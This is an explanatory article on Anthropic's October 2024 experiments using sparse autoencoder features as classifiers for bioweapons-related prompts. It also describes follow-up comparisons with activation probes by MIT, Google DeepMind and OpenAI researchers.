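# Anthropic's October 2024 study of dictionary-learning features as classifiers

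## How a classifier can read a language model's internal activations

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces any reply, and developers can train a small classifier on those numbers to flag harmful prompts. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team asked whether such a classifier should take as input the raw activations or a translation of them into features that a person can name. Their test case was prompts related to bioweapons.

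Developers have other ways to prevent harmful output, such as further training and standing instructions to the model. Bricken and colleagues were interested in classifiers because they might fail on different prompts than those methods do, in which case a developer can use them together. A classifier that reads activations also takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

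### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The October 2024 classifiers used vectors from the middle of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of a token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it.

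The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behavior, so there is no particular reason for the 17th coordinate to mean anything. If the vector represents a concept at all, it more likely does so as a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many coordinates. Trained models depart from this somewhat. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of one model had extreme values. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

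The simplest tool for finding a useful direction is the activation probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe for harmful prompts is usually a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

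Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training uses labeled examples to adjust w and b, and does not change the language model.

With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred labeled prompts, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Reducing an already tiny weight to zero barely lowers this penalty, so L2 shrinks the weights but leaves most of them nonzero. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values, so shrinking a weight by a given amount lowers the penalty equally, however small the weight has become. Weights that contribute little then drop to exactly zero, and the classifier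 uses only a few inputs.

The penalty also determines whether the choice of coordinates affects a classifier's predictions. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that logistic regression makes the same predictions after any rotation of its inputs if it uses an L2 penalty, but not if it uses an L1 penalty. If only a few inputs are relevant, the number of training examples required with L1 grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Any method unaffected by rotation requires, in the worst case, a number at least proportional to the total number of inputs. In a simulation with 100 training examples, one relevant input and up to 1,000 inputs in all, Ng found that the L1 classifier's error rate stayed very low while the L2 classifier's rapidly approached 50%. Bricken and colleagues used L2 for raw activations and L1 for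 features, which is the natural pairing if features are meaningful axes and raw coordinates are not.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. It is the usual tool of dictionary learning, the general name for methods that describe data as combinations of a few entries from a learned list. In its basic form it consists of two equations and a training loss:

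f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The encoder matrix W_enc computes a score for each feature, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec then approximately reconstructs the original vector, and each of its columns is the direction that one feature adds. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of the original vector that the decoder fails to rebuild. Training uses no labels. The squared term in the loss penalizes reconstruction error, the sum penalizes feature activity, and λ sets their relative weight.

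Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied essentially this design to a one-layer language model. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors and, in the run they studied most closely, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons (the network's individual units) into 4,096 features. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest scores, partly because the penalty pushes the score of every active feature toward zero.

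Features are appealing because individual neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in the 2023 model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. The overlapping features interfere little with each other as long as few of them occur together. If superposition is the cause, relabeling the neurons could not separate the concepts, but a longer list of directions might, and an SAE tries to learn such a list. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), polysemantic neurons also arise when non-overlapping features are simply rotated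 relative to the neurons, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

An SAE may not find the concept a given classifier needs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a specified structure. One concept may be spread over several features, or a specialized feature may activate in place of a general one in some cases the general one should cover. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the activations.

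### Features add no information

All of this leaves a puzzle. An SAE computes its features from the activations and from nothing else, so the features cannot contain anything about the prompt that the activations lack. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality, where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(label; f) ≤ I(label; h)

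In practice the features usually contain less, because the reconstruction error drops out. How could a classifier do better with them?

Alain and Bengio had met the same difficulty when they compared the layers of image networks. Each layer works only from the one before, so it cannot add information about the image. Yet in ResNet-50, then a standard network, the error rate of their probes fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. They illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion and a dump of raw file data, which contained more information but would be less useful to someone who had to run. Later layers make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) also concludes that a linear probe can do better on a later representation without any lost information being recovered.

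A feature classifier has limited room to improve on a probe that reads the activations directly. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had no ReLU, its features would be f = Wh, where h is the activation vector. A classifier with weights v on those features would compute v·(Wh) = (Wᵀv)·h, which is an activation probe with weights Wᵀv. Any decision rule available from the features would also be available from the activations.

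A change of basis can still make the right rule easier to find. An L1 penalty favors rules that need few features, so if "mentions a dangerous pathogen" is one feature rather than a mixture of 3,000 coordinates, a small training set may be enough. The SAE in effect adds information learned from a very large number of unlabeled activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) called this an inductive bias and expected it to matter most when labels are scarce, unbalanced or wrong. The other possible gain comes from two nonlinear steps. The ReLU discards weak and negative scores, and a second, more important step combines many tokens into one verdict.

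### From tokens to a prompt

A prompt of 200 tokens yields 200 activation vectors, but logistic regression accepts only one, so the vectors have to be reduced to one. Last-token reading uses only the vector at the final token, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens because the model processes text from left to right. Max-pooling takes the highest value of each feature, or each raw activation coordinate, across the prompt. Bricken and colleagues tried both methods and described them as "inherently lossy".

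Max-pooling loses different information depending on whether it is applied to raw activations or to feature scores. In a model with two-dimensional activations, prompt A might have two tokens, with activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and prompt B a single token at (3, 3). If the concept of interest lies along the diagonal, its feature is the direction (1, 1)/√2. Each token of prompt A scores (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 on this feature, and the token of prompt B scores (3 + 3)/√2 = 4.24. Max-pooling the raw activations gives (3, 3) for both prompts and so hides this difference, while max-pooling the feature scores preserves it.

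| Prompt | Activations | Highest value of each coordinate | Highest value of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | (3, 3) | 1.41 |
| B | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 4.24 |

Pooling each coordinate separately gives the two prompts identical vectors, so no classifier using those vectors can distinguish the prompts. For prompt A, the pool combines a 3 from one token with a 3 from another, producing a vector that no token in the prompt had. Pooling the feature keeps the prompts distinct because the feature combines coordinates within each token, before pooling takes the maximum across tokens.

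This does not violate the data processing inequality. The features contain no information beyond what is in the full set of activations, but pooled features can retain information that pooled activations lose. The benefit depends on having the right direction, since a prompt with one token at (2, 0) would also score 1.41 on this feature, the same as prompt A.

The ReLU had no effect in the example because all the scores were positive. An experiment at OpenAI suggests that it may matter little in practice too. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE features beat raw activations, and max-pooling the SAE's scores before the cutoff that sets most features to zero worked equally well.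 This suggests that the gain comes from the basis and the pooling. But comparing SAE features with raw activations in this way may be unfair, because raw coordinates are poorly suited to pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues made this objection to the October 2024 comparison and proposed a better baseline, an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

Most of these studies compare classifiers by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is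 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The measure is convenient for research because it averages over all cutoffs, but a developer who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand prompts needs to know the catch rate at the cutoff that meets that limit.

### Results before October 2024

By the end of 2023 there was decent evidence that people could make sense of SAE features. In the study by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, one author scored 412 samples of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths. The median feature scored 12, and the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also reported,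 based on automated scoring, that its features were more interpretable than those from comparable methods.

An early attempt to use such features as inputs for a classifier performed poorly. A participant in the autumn 2023 cohort of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, described it in a forum post, *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*. The task was to sort short film reviews into positive and negative using the last token's activations from two small models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m. Logistic regression did consistently worse on the SAE encodings than on the original activations. A commenter who examined the code found that a likely reason was that the layer 2 SAE had the same two features active on every review. The classifier therefore had only two numbers to use, from features learned for reconstructing general text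 rather than identifying sentiment. SAEs for the final layers had hundreds of active features across the dataset but still did worse than the original activations. Because the test did not pool features across tokens, it could not have shown any advantage that depends on pooling.

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues used classification to grade the SAEs themselves. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, fitted a logistic regression to each feature separately, and recorded the best single feature for each task. They reasoned that a good SAE should contain a feature for most of these concepts. Single features did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream, and on GPT-4 the scores improved during SAE training, although that training used no labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which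 features are natural for a model to have. Single coordinates were also a weak baseline, because a concept can lie along any direction. The comparison did not include an ordinary activation probe, which weighs all the coordinates together.

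## The October 2024 experiments on bioweapons-related prompts

Bricken and colleagues published their comparison on October 16, 2024, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team posts its research. They asked readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. They plotted most of their results as bar charts, gave exact scores for only one comparison, and did not explain two of their more surprising findings.

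Researchers had proposed many uses for SAE features, but the authors acknowledged that many of the hoped-for benefits had not yet appeared. One proposal was that the features could make better classifiers, and a team could check this with labeled data.

### Prompts, models and SAEs

The classifiers had to separate harmful from harmless prompts within one subject. Biological vocabulary alone would not be enough to tell them apart, since a harmless prompt might ask about recovery from pneumonia. All the training prompts were synthetic. The test data consisted of five synthetic sets, numbered 1 to 5, and one set labeled "human". The first synthetic set came from the same distribution as the training data, and the third was a translation of the second.

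The team ran the comparison on two language models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. In both models, the classifiers used activations from the middle layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had chosen the same location in Sonnet for their SAEs because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

A general-purpose SAE was not good enough for this task. A month before the classifier results, four of the same researchers described a search for bioweapons-related features in Sonnet in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Even their largest SAE, with 34 million features, contained few. The most relevant ones concerned supplies for dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic bioweapons-related text to the SAE's training data,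 the most predictive features became specific to pathogens. They saw this as a way to avoid training an SAE that learned every feature in a layer, which might need more compute than developers can currently use for pretraining.

Anthropic trained the October sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a data mix with extra biology text. The SAE for Sonnet had one million features, compared with 34 million in the largest earlier SAE.

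For the 18-layer model, the team chose the strength of each classifier's L1 or L2 penalty based on its performance on held-out prompts from the first synthetic set. The Sonnet experiment didn't include that set, so the team used the second synthetic set instead. Training and tuning therefore both favored classifiers that worked on synthetic prompts, and Sonnet's results on the second set come from data already used to tune the classifiers.

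### Synthetic prompts favored features, human prompts did not

On the synthetic sets, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations on the 18-layer model, or perhaps slightly better, and they outperformed the other methods on Sonnet. On the human set, however, reading only the last token beat max-pooling on the 18-layer model, and raw activations slightly beat features on Sonnet.

Bricken and colleagues credited pooling with putting features ahead of raw activations on every synthetic dataset. They reported that pooling also helped raw-activation classifiers on those datasets, but this effect may not be general. In Tillman and Mossing's later experiments on GPT-4o, max-pooling lowered the scores of raw-activation classifiers.

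The human-written set is especially important among the six test sets because a deployed filter mostly receives prompts written by people. The other five, like the training data, were synthetic.

The authors were not sure why last-token reading did better on it, but they raised overfitting as one possibility. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, because it counts a feature as active for the whole prompt if the feature is active at any token. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active at an average token. If the October SAE was similar, last-token reading would give the classifier at most a few hundred nonzero numbers per prompt, and max-pooling could give it tens of thousands. Some of those will match the labels by chance or because of a quirk in the training set.

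The L1 penalty should remove most of the useless features. But the team chose the penalty's strength using synthetic prompts, so a quirk that appeared in both the training and validation data would have looked useful at both stages. The team also suggested that such quirks, or spurious correlations, had contributed to the difference, and found one by inspecting the features.

They also suggested pooling by attention instead, which they thought might help raw activations as well as features.

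### Translated and encoded prompts

Features had their clearest numerical advantage on the third synthetic set. This set contained the second set's prompts rewritten in languages such as Korean and Hebrew and in encodings such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. With an SAE trained on data that was 90% biology text, the feature classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the activation probe. This means the feature classifier ranked the harmless prompt as more harmful in about 4% of harmful–harmless pairs, and the activation probe did so in about 10%. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

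In one example from Bricken and colleagues, the activation probe classified a question about pneumonia differently depending on whether the writer used standard spelling or text-message shorthand. The feature classifier labeled both versions harmless.

A plausible explanation for the result is that many of Sonnet's features respond to the same concept in several languages, as Templeton and colleagues had found. If a classifier learns a weight for such a feature from English prompts, that weight will also apply to Korean prompts. Training a probe on activations does not similarly favor directions that work in every language.

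How strongly this supports better generalization depends on the kind of change in the prompts. Translation changes a prompt's language but keeps the request and any patterns left by the process that generated it. The human set came from a different source, and the features had no advantage on it. This explains how Anthropic could present the results as a sign that features may generalize better to new formats, while Tillman and Mossing cited the same work as evidence that max-pooled SAE classifiers generalize poorly.

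### Chat tags and biology text

Besides pooling, Bricken and colleagues identified two choices that made a large difference. The first was whether to include the Human and Assistant tags that mark who is speaking in a chat transcript. The language model, the SAE and the classifier were trained on separate datasets, and the data for the SAE and the classifier had to include the tags if the language model's data did and omit them otherwise. Adding the tags to the classifier's data raised the features' scores, and the authors noted that consistency also mattered for activation probes.

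A missing tag is easy to overlook because it does not cause an error. The model still computes activations, but the text is formatted differently from its usual input, so the SAE has to convert activations unlike those it was trained on into features. A team that compared features with raw activations using the wrong format could conclude that features were useless when the formatting was the problem.

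The second choice, adding extra biology text to the SAE's training data, improved results on every set except the human-written one. The added text was synthetic, so the SAE may have learned features that suit machine-generated prompts about biology better than human-written ones. Anthropic did not test this explanation. It is also uncertain whether the benefit extends to other tasks. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later added prompts from their own classification task to the text they used to adapt an SAE, and saw no significant difference.

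### What the reconstruction error contained

A feature classifier does not use the SAE's reconstruction error. To test whether this mattered, Bricken and colleagues built a classifier that used both the features and the error, which they called the residual. They first trained an L2-penalized logistic regression on the residual, which gave one probability for each prompt. They then appended that probability to the features and trained the usual feature classifier on the combined list. In cases where features alone had done worse than raw activations, such as Sonnet with last-token reading, adding the probability closed the gap.

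They also tested the residual by itself, and it did about as well as both the features and the raw activations. This seems odd at first, because the residual should be of little use if the SAE has extracted the meaningful content of the activations.

The authors did not investigate further, but they offered a hypothesis based on shrinkage. Because the sparsity penalty pushes scores toward zero, a standard SAE reports each feature as somewhat weaker than it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrated the effect with an SAE that has a single feature. Suppose the true strength of the feature is x and the SAE reports f. Training then minimizes

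(x − f)² + λf

and the minimum lies at f = x − λ/2, provided that x is larger than λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 1, the SAE reports 1/2 instead of 1, and the other 1/2 stays in the residual. With x = 3 it reports 2.5, and again 1/2 is left over. In this simple case the residual reveals that the feature is present, though not how strongly. For a classifier that may be enough.

Shrinkage itself is well documented. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured it in a small artificial model by keeping the set of active features fixed and refitting their strengths. Refitting raised the strengths by 22.5% in an SAE with an L1 penalty and hardly changed them in one that keeps only the k largest scores.

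It is less clear that shrinkage explains the classification result. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of newer SAEs that are less prone to shrinkage. They found that a linear function of the original activations could still predict about half of the error vector. If that function were only undoing shrinkage, its output would point in nearly the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was around 0.5. They interpreted this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large parts of the activation space.

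This suggests that the residual may also have classified prompts so well because it contains concepts for which the SAE has no feature. The earlier SAEs on Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to about a third unexplained, and the search for bioweapons-related features had already shown that relevant concepts can be missing. The combined classifier also supports this explanation, because adding the residual should have made little difference if it held only faint copies of features already on the list. Smith and colleagues reported a related loss on their own task, where activation probes that read only the SAE's reconstruction did worse on unfamiliar data than probes on the full activations.

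However, adding the residual makes the classifier harder to interpret. A reader can look up what each feature responds to, but the extra probability comes from an ordinary activation probe and is as opaque as that probe.

### Decision trees

The team also tried decision trees, which are easier to follow than logistic regression. A decision tree sorts each prompt through a series of questions about single inputs, such as whether one feature's value exceeds a threshold. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions applied to any prompt. Bricken and colleagues compared several depths, again using held-out prompts from the first synthetic set, and chose a depth of five.

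The decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression. Trees trained on features beat those trained on raw activations, as the authors expected if each feature stands for one concept. Comparing trees favors features, because a tree splits on one input at a time and, unlike logistic regression, cannot combine raw coordinates into a meaningful direction.

To show how readable a decision tree can be, the authors drew a simplified one of depth two. It used three features, about dangerous pathogens, their dispersal and their survival. The thresholds were all close to zero, so each split in effect tested whether a feature was active at all. The authors suggested such a tree for situations where understanding a decision matters more than accuracy. A reviewer could trace the exact path to the verdict on a flagged prompt, which is not practical with a weighted sum of thousands of numbers.

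### A flaw in the training data

The most distinctive result came from looking at which prompts in the dataset activated the features with the most influence on a classifier's verdict. One of these features responded to instructions about formatting academic publications, such as word counts and italics. It often had a large negative weight, which pushed the verdict toward "harmless".

Formatting should have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. The authors found the feature for academic formatting instructions active in 10–15% of the examples in synthetic sets 1 to 3. A strong majority of those examples were harmless, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in its data. Suppose that half of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and that 120 of the 1,000 contain such instructions, of which 100 are harmless. A prompt with academic formatting then has a one in six chance of being harmful,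 compared with one in two for all prompts. A classifier that ignored this would do worse on the training set. The authors noted that a language model might reasonably associate academic style with innocent purposes, but a filter that relies on this association will classify some requests by their presentation.

They then set the feature to zero for every prompt and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on the synthetic sets except the fourth and fifth, and the effect on the human set was neutral.

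One would expect this pattern if several datasets shared the same correlation. Where academic formatting usually accompanies harmless requests, the feature helps the classifier answer correctly, so removing it lowers accuracy. If formatting were a real sign of harmlessness, accuracy should have fallen on the human set too. Such instructions may be rare in prompts written by people, or equally common in harmful and harmless ones. Either way, the feature had raised the classifier's scores on synthetic data without improving its performance on the human set.

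The same weakness also misled the activation probe, which shows that it lay in the data and not in the features.

A classifier that learns a flaw in its training set will score well on a test set with the same flaw, so the high scores on synthetic sets 1 to 3 probably overstate how well either method detects danger. Features led by 0.96 to 0.90 on the third set, which is a translation of the second and so has the same correlation. A feature that recognizes academic formatting in several languages would have helped there, so some of the lead may come from a shortcut that works across languages rather than from better recognition of the subject. The authors did not report the two scores with the formatting feature removed, which would have tested this directly.

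Bricken and colleagues considered features particularly well suited to finding such problems in labeled text. They thought individual neurons were probably the next best option, though less specific and harder to interpret. Older methods that count words are easy to read but miss abstract patterns such as "sounds like a request for a journal article". Bricken and colleagues argued that features are better for this purpose but did not run the alternatives on their data. Smith and colleagues also used SAE features to find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in their own dataset, although they thought they could plausibly have found these differences by other means with more time.

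### The authors' verdict

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that using features as classifiers adds significant complexity. A developer must first train an SAE on the language model, probably with extra text on the subject of interest, and then run it on the activations of every prompt. An activation probe requires neither step. The researchers called raw activations a strong baseline that may be the better choice when performance matters more than the specific benefits of features.

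## Tests against stronger baselines in early 2025

The October 2024 comparison covered one subject, and other researchers had no access to its prompts. Between February and April 2025, groups led from MIT, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ran their own comparisons on other tasks. The MIT and Google DeepMind groups found that activation probes usually did better than feature classifiers, while OpenAI's results were more favorable to features. The two negative studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both.

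### Choosing among methods on 113 datasets

Early results from the MIT-led work were promising. In a version posted online a few months before the paper, feature classifiers beat the alternatives 27% of the time across about 60 datasets and a range of training-set sizes, and more often when labels were scarce or wrong. By February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues had nearly doubled the number of datasets and no longer found an advantage.

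Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included whether a headline had run on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the prompts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and took the last token's activations at layer 20, where activation probes did best. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. For each task, they compared each feature's average score on positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to those. For the activation probes, they allowed five methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

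For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues twice selected the method that scored best on held-out validation examples, as a practitioner normally would. They chose once from only the five activation methods and once with feature classifiers added, then compared the test scores of the two selected methods. With plenty of balanced training data, a feature classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower with feature classifiers included.

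Adding another method to choose from can lower test performance because validation scores are noisy. Suppose an activation probe scores 0.90 on validation and 0.91 on the test, while a feature classifier scores 0.92 and 0.89. A researcher who picks the method with the higher validation score will use the feature classifier and lose 0.02 on the test. A researcher who looked only at the tasks where features happened to do best on the test would miss this loss.

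Features should help least when data is plentiful, so the group made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Under some of these conditions the rule chose feature classifiers for as many as 40 datasets, but the average did not improve meaningfully at any setting. For the flipped labels, they compared a single feature classifier directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were wrong too and could not be used to choose a method. They also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

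### Attention probes

These tests used only the last token, and Bricken and colleagues had credited pooling for the features' lead. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with max-pooled features on 60 randomly chosen datasets. Max-pooled raw coordinates, the October 2024 baseline, did poorly in their tests, so they used an attention probe instead:

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + a_T(v·h_T)

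a_t = exp(q·h_t) / (exp(q·h₁) + exp(q·h₂) + … + exp(q·h_T))

Here h_t is the activation vector at token t of a prompt with T tokens. Training adjusts the vector v, which serves the same purpose as w in an ordinary probe, and the vector q, which determines how much each token counts. The weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. If three tokens have v·h equal to 4, 0 and 0, and q·h equal to 5, 0 and 0, the first token gets a weight of about 0.99 and the prompt scores 3.95, compared with 1.33 for a plain average.

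An attention probe combines the coordinates within each token before it combines tokens, which is also what made pooled features useful. In the earlier example, coordinate pooling made prompts A and B identical. An attention probe with v along the diagonal scores them 1.41 and 4.24, the same scores the pooled feature gave, without an SAE.

| Feature classifier reads | Activation probe reads | Features win |
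|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen by validation score | Last token or all tokens with attention, chosen by validation score | 8.7% |

Pooling raised the features' win rate about ninefold, but more than half of that gain disappeared when the baseline could also use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about Anthropic's result. The features' small lead there may have come from a weak baseline, or the bioweapons prompts may belong to the minority of datasets on which features win.

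The same objection applies to a more favorable result by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025). They found that feature classifiers beat activation probes on safety-related datasets when they pooled several tokens, used all the SAE's features and recorded each feature only as on or off. But the activation probes used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried recording features as on or off in their own setup and found no significant benefit.

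### A feature for "living room"

In eight of the tasks, the test data differed in kind from the training data. Some test prompts were in another language, and some named cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Feature classifiers often did worse on these tasks than logistic regression on activations.

In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the altered test set was in French. One feature that responded to mentions of living rooms reached an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not respond to the French one.

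This contrasts with Anthropic's finding that features led 0.96 to 0.90 on translated and encoded prompts. The tasks differ, since bioweapons are a subject and "living room" is a phrase, and a feature tied to the English words fits the "living room" training data well. The SAEs differ too, since Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English. But Tillman and Mossing found something similar with GPT-4o, on subjects closer to Anthropic's. They trained classifiers on English passages to detect harassment and violence, then tested them on passages in other languages. Max-pooled feature classifiers transferred less well than last-token activation probes that had done equally well in English. An advantage for features on translated text therefore seems to depend on the SAE and the task.

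Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in AUC on altered data. For three tasks, they had o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rank the eight features in a classifier by how relevant their descriptions sounded. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop, so most of it came from features that were relevant but did not transfer.

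### Finding flaws without an SAE

Bricken and colleagues had thought that features were particularly good for exposing flaws in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find two such flaws, then asked whether an ordinary probe would have revealed them too.

In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers then ran an activation probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored highest on punctuation.

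The second case is more favorable to features. CoLA is a widely used collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it contradicted the labels looked wrong to the researchers too. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. By that standard, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong, compared with the 13% disagreement that CoLA's creators had found with human judges. An activation probe also picked out mislabeled sentences. However, on sentences where the majority verdict contradicted the label, the single feature was more accurate than a classifier with 128 features, which in turn was considerably more accurate than the activation probe.

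One would hope for this result from a feature that the SAE learned without labels, because a classifier that uses a single number has little capacity to fit labeling errors. The benefit is limited, though, because all three classifiers were about equally accurate overall on the corrected labels. The single feature must therefore have made more errors than the other two on the sentences that CoLA had labeled correctly.

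Features did have practical advantages in this work. Public tools already provide descriptions and examples for Gemma Scope's features, so a researcher can look them up. A feature classifier can also reveal several patterns separately, whereas an activation probe gives only one direction to inspect, and the strongest pattern typically dominates it.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described their study in an informal post in March 2025. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted evidence that it was producing results. They reasoned that if SAEs could eventually support ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, SAEs should already make some ordinary task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They expected a classifier with few features to ignore accidental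 patterns and therefore generalize better to unfamiliar data.

The classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts from other sources. They altered many of the prompts to make the task harder. Some alterations disguised a harmful request, and others kept alarming text but made the request harmless. The out-of-distribution set used alterations that did not appear in training.

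Activation probes reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single feature could fit even the training set. Classifiers with around 20 features fitted it and did well on in-distribution test prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team fine-tuned them on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap.

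Max-pooling helped only slightly in this setting. The team suspected this was because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that ends the user's turn.

Part of the shortfall came from the SAEs' reconstruction error, which mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the original SAE's reconstruction scored 0.0018 lower than an ordinary activation probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. After fine-tuning, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039.

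The baseline scored 0.999, so the study could show that features did worse but hardly that they did better. Features had also helped the baseline by exposing a flaw in the data. While inspecting an early feature classifier, the team noticed that one of its best features responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, and only the harmless ones included questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the activation probes would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and generalized worse. They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks from activation probes alone without reading through the data, but noted that Kantamneni and colleagues had caught comparable flaws without an SAE.

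They suggested several explanations for the features' poor performance and guessed that the cause was a mixture of them. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even an excellent SAE would have no short list of features for it. The SAE may have missed relevant concepts or learned them messily. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, so limiting a classifier to a few features would not keep it from relying on the accidental ones.

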